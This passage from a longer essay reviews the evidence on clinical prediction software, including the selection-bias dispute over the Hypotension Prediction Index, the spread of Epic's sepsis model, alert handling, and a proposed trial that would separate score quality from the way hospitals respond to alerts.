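The most widely tested AI product in surgery in recent years is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure and is sold by the American company Edwards Lifesciences. Anaesthetic drugs lower blood pressure, and anaesthetists usually try to keep average arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg because long periods below that are associated with kidney and heart damage. The software analyses the shape of each pressure wave and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score above 85 means a drop is likely within minutes.

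Hatib, Jian and colleagues (2018) developed the Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure during surgery, and reported an AUC of 0.95 for predictions made 15 minutes ahead. Early trials had conflicting results. Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020) randomised 68 patients in Amsterdam, and those whose anaesthetists had the index spent a median of 8 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 33 minutes for the others. Maheshwari and colleagues (2020) randomised 214 patients in the United States and found no difference, but anaesthetists in that trial did not act on about half of the alerts.

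The dispute over validation concerns how the developers chose their examples. They took warning examples from the minutes before the pressure fell below 65, and safe examples only from stretches in which it stayed above 75. In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* (2022), Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that this made the task artificially easy.

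Suppose 100 patients have a pressure of 70, and 30 of them are about to drop below 65. The developers' rule excludes the other 70, who will recover, because their pressure is not above 75. Every patient with a pressure of 70 in the remaining data is then about to drop below 65, so a program that raises the alarm at 70 looks perfect, though it would be wrong seven times out of ten in the operating theatre.

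If this criticism is right, the index should do little better than the pressure reading on the monitor. In a 2024 study of patients having noncardiac surgery, Mulder and colleagues found that a plain pressure threshold predicted drops in blood pressure as well as the index did. In 2025, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues published a trial of about 900 patients having abdominal surgery at 28 Spanish hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury affected 6.1% of patients treated with the index and 7.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

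The index had advantages that the early developers lacked. It took its data directly from the patient, addressed a problem that anaesthetists can treat at once, and came from an established manufacturer. Its history still resembles that of the neural networks of the 1990s. In both cases the first result was excellent, the comparison was weak, and a simple method did as well.

### Does the software fit the work?

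Miller and Masarie's criticism of the Greek oracle does not apply to Epic's alarm, because nobody has to consult it. Instead, it interrupts people who did not ask for advice. A doctor could ignore the Leeds program by not walking over to the computer, but a ward team that gets 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that occurs in the next 12 hours has to spend time on each one or learn to dismiss them.

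The New Jersey hospitals took this problem seriously. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee at the flagship hospital first checked how often the alerts fired and for whom, then reduced their sensitivity. It set three alert levels and sent the alerts to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse. This work took much longer than switching on the software. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, recommend this kind of preparation and think developers often ignore how advice will reach the bedside until late in a project.

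Some hospitals lack even the data that clinical AI needs. McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024), in *Building a house without foundations?*, interviewed 59 intensive care professionals in 24 countries. Most liked the idea of AI, but only a few large hospitals in rich countries had the digital equipment it needs. Nearly all the other ICUs, in rich and poor countries alike, lacked it. Van Ginneken's 1999 complaints about paper records still apply to those units.

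Hospitals with electronic records have adopted predictive software on a scale that MYCIN's builders never saw. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model. In a national survey covering 2023, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, mostly supplied with their electronic records. Only 61% of those hospitals had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients.

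Doctors' overall use of AI is similarly high, but few use it for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 doctors, 66% used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. The most common use, at 21%, was writing notes and billing codes, while only 12% used AI to help with diagnosis.

Note-writing tools avoid most of the problems in this history. The software drafts the note from the audio of the consultation, so the doctor types less. She can check the draft against what she has just heard, and a mistake in a note is usually easier to put right than a wrong treatment. Nobody has to agree on rules for the software to follow. The spread of these tools supports the view that doctors will use software that saves them time, but it is little evidence of whether they will take advice on treatment from a computer.

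### Opacity and responsibility

The spread of the Epic model is evidence against the idea that opacity kept the early systems out. Hundreds of hospitals installed this commercial product before independent researchers had tested it properly, even though outsiders could not freely inspect how it worked. The second version is harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals are adopting it because it comes with their records software and works better.

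Secrecy still did harm, because a regression is easy to read if its maker publishes the weights. Outside doctors who saw that an antibiotic order raised the sepsis score might have objected at once, as the pneumonia project's doctors did when they read the rule about asthma. Both models used a sign of what doctors were doing as a sign of how ill the patient was.

Hospital managers buy the software, but clinicians respond to its alerts. TREWS showed reasons with its alerts, and thousands of clinicians used it in routine care, but nobody compared it with a version that gave no reasons. Pinsky and colleagues expect explanations to matter most when an alert contradicts what the clinician already thinks. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Supported Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units*, a review from February 2026, still lists trust and accountability among the unsolved problems.

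Large language models, which write and interpret text, make opacity a bigger problem because their answers can sound well reasoned when they are wrong. They had barely reached the ICU by mid-2024. Berkhout and colleagues found 30 studies of them but no unit that had built one into its work. Specialists were still working out how to test them in May 2026, when an international group published *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (2026).

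### Have the old obstacles gone?

Miller's claim that diagnostic software was already everywhere is easier to defend now than in 1994. Prediction models run in the background of most American hospitals, often without staff thinking of them as AI. But their spread owes more to electronic records than to the methods of the early systems, and wide use does not guarantee quality, since Epic's first sepsis model was widely used but performed poorly.

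An optimist could argue that the history no longer applies. Dybowski tested his network on 90 patients, while Wong and colleagues tested Epic's model on more than 200,000 visits. Software now collects its own data, hospitals can retrain models on local patients, and at least one large randomised trial has found fewer deaths. Systems that diagnose difficult cases are far more capable than those of the 1990s. On this view, the early developers had the right idea too early, and few models have been tested because trials take a long time.

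A sceptic can point to the same evidence. Most ICU models still get no further than publication, as was the case before 2020, although data and computing power have grown enormously. Hospitals bought a poor sepsis alarm, and more than 100 organisations were still using its first version in August 2025. The New Jersey hospitals reported fewer deaths using a mediocre score with a well-organised response. The blood pressure index did not reduce kidney injury, despite excellent data. On this reading, the hard part has always been deciding who should do what when a warning arrives.

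The sceptic better explains why results vary so much between hospitals with similar software, while the optimist better explains the gains of the second Epic model, which came from improvements to the model itself. The evidence on deaths does not yet favour either, because no published study has varied the quality of the prediction and the organisation of the response separately.

A trial could do this by assigning hospitals at random to one of four arrangements:

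| | Alerts go to ward staff | Alerts go to a rapid response team |
|---|---|---|
| **NEWS, added up from vital signs** | Simple score, ordinary response | Simple score, organised response |
| **eCART, the best AI score in 2024** | Better score, ordinary response | Better score, organised response |

If the old obstacles were mainly technical, deaths should be lower with the better score (bottom row) than with the simple one (top row), whoever receives the alerts. If they were mainly organisational, deaths should be lower in the right-hand column, and the choice of score should matter little. Suppose 0.95% of patients die with the simple score, as in the comparison units of the nursing-record trial, and the better score would cut this to 0.75%. Researchers would need about 33,000 admissions per row for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more to allow for similarities between patients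 in the same hospital. Large hospital groups admit that many patients in a year.

Two cheaper studies would also help. If equipment is the main obstacle, the few ICUs that McLennan and colleagues found ready for AI should by now be using many more models than the rest. A hospital that believes its alarm saves lives could switch it off on randomly chosen wards, keep the response team and training there, and see whether more patients die. Few hospitals would agree to this once staff trusted the alarm, so the best time to run the test is before the software goes live everywhere.
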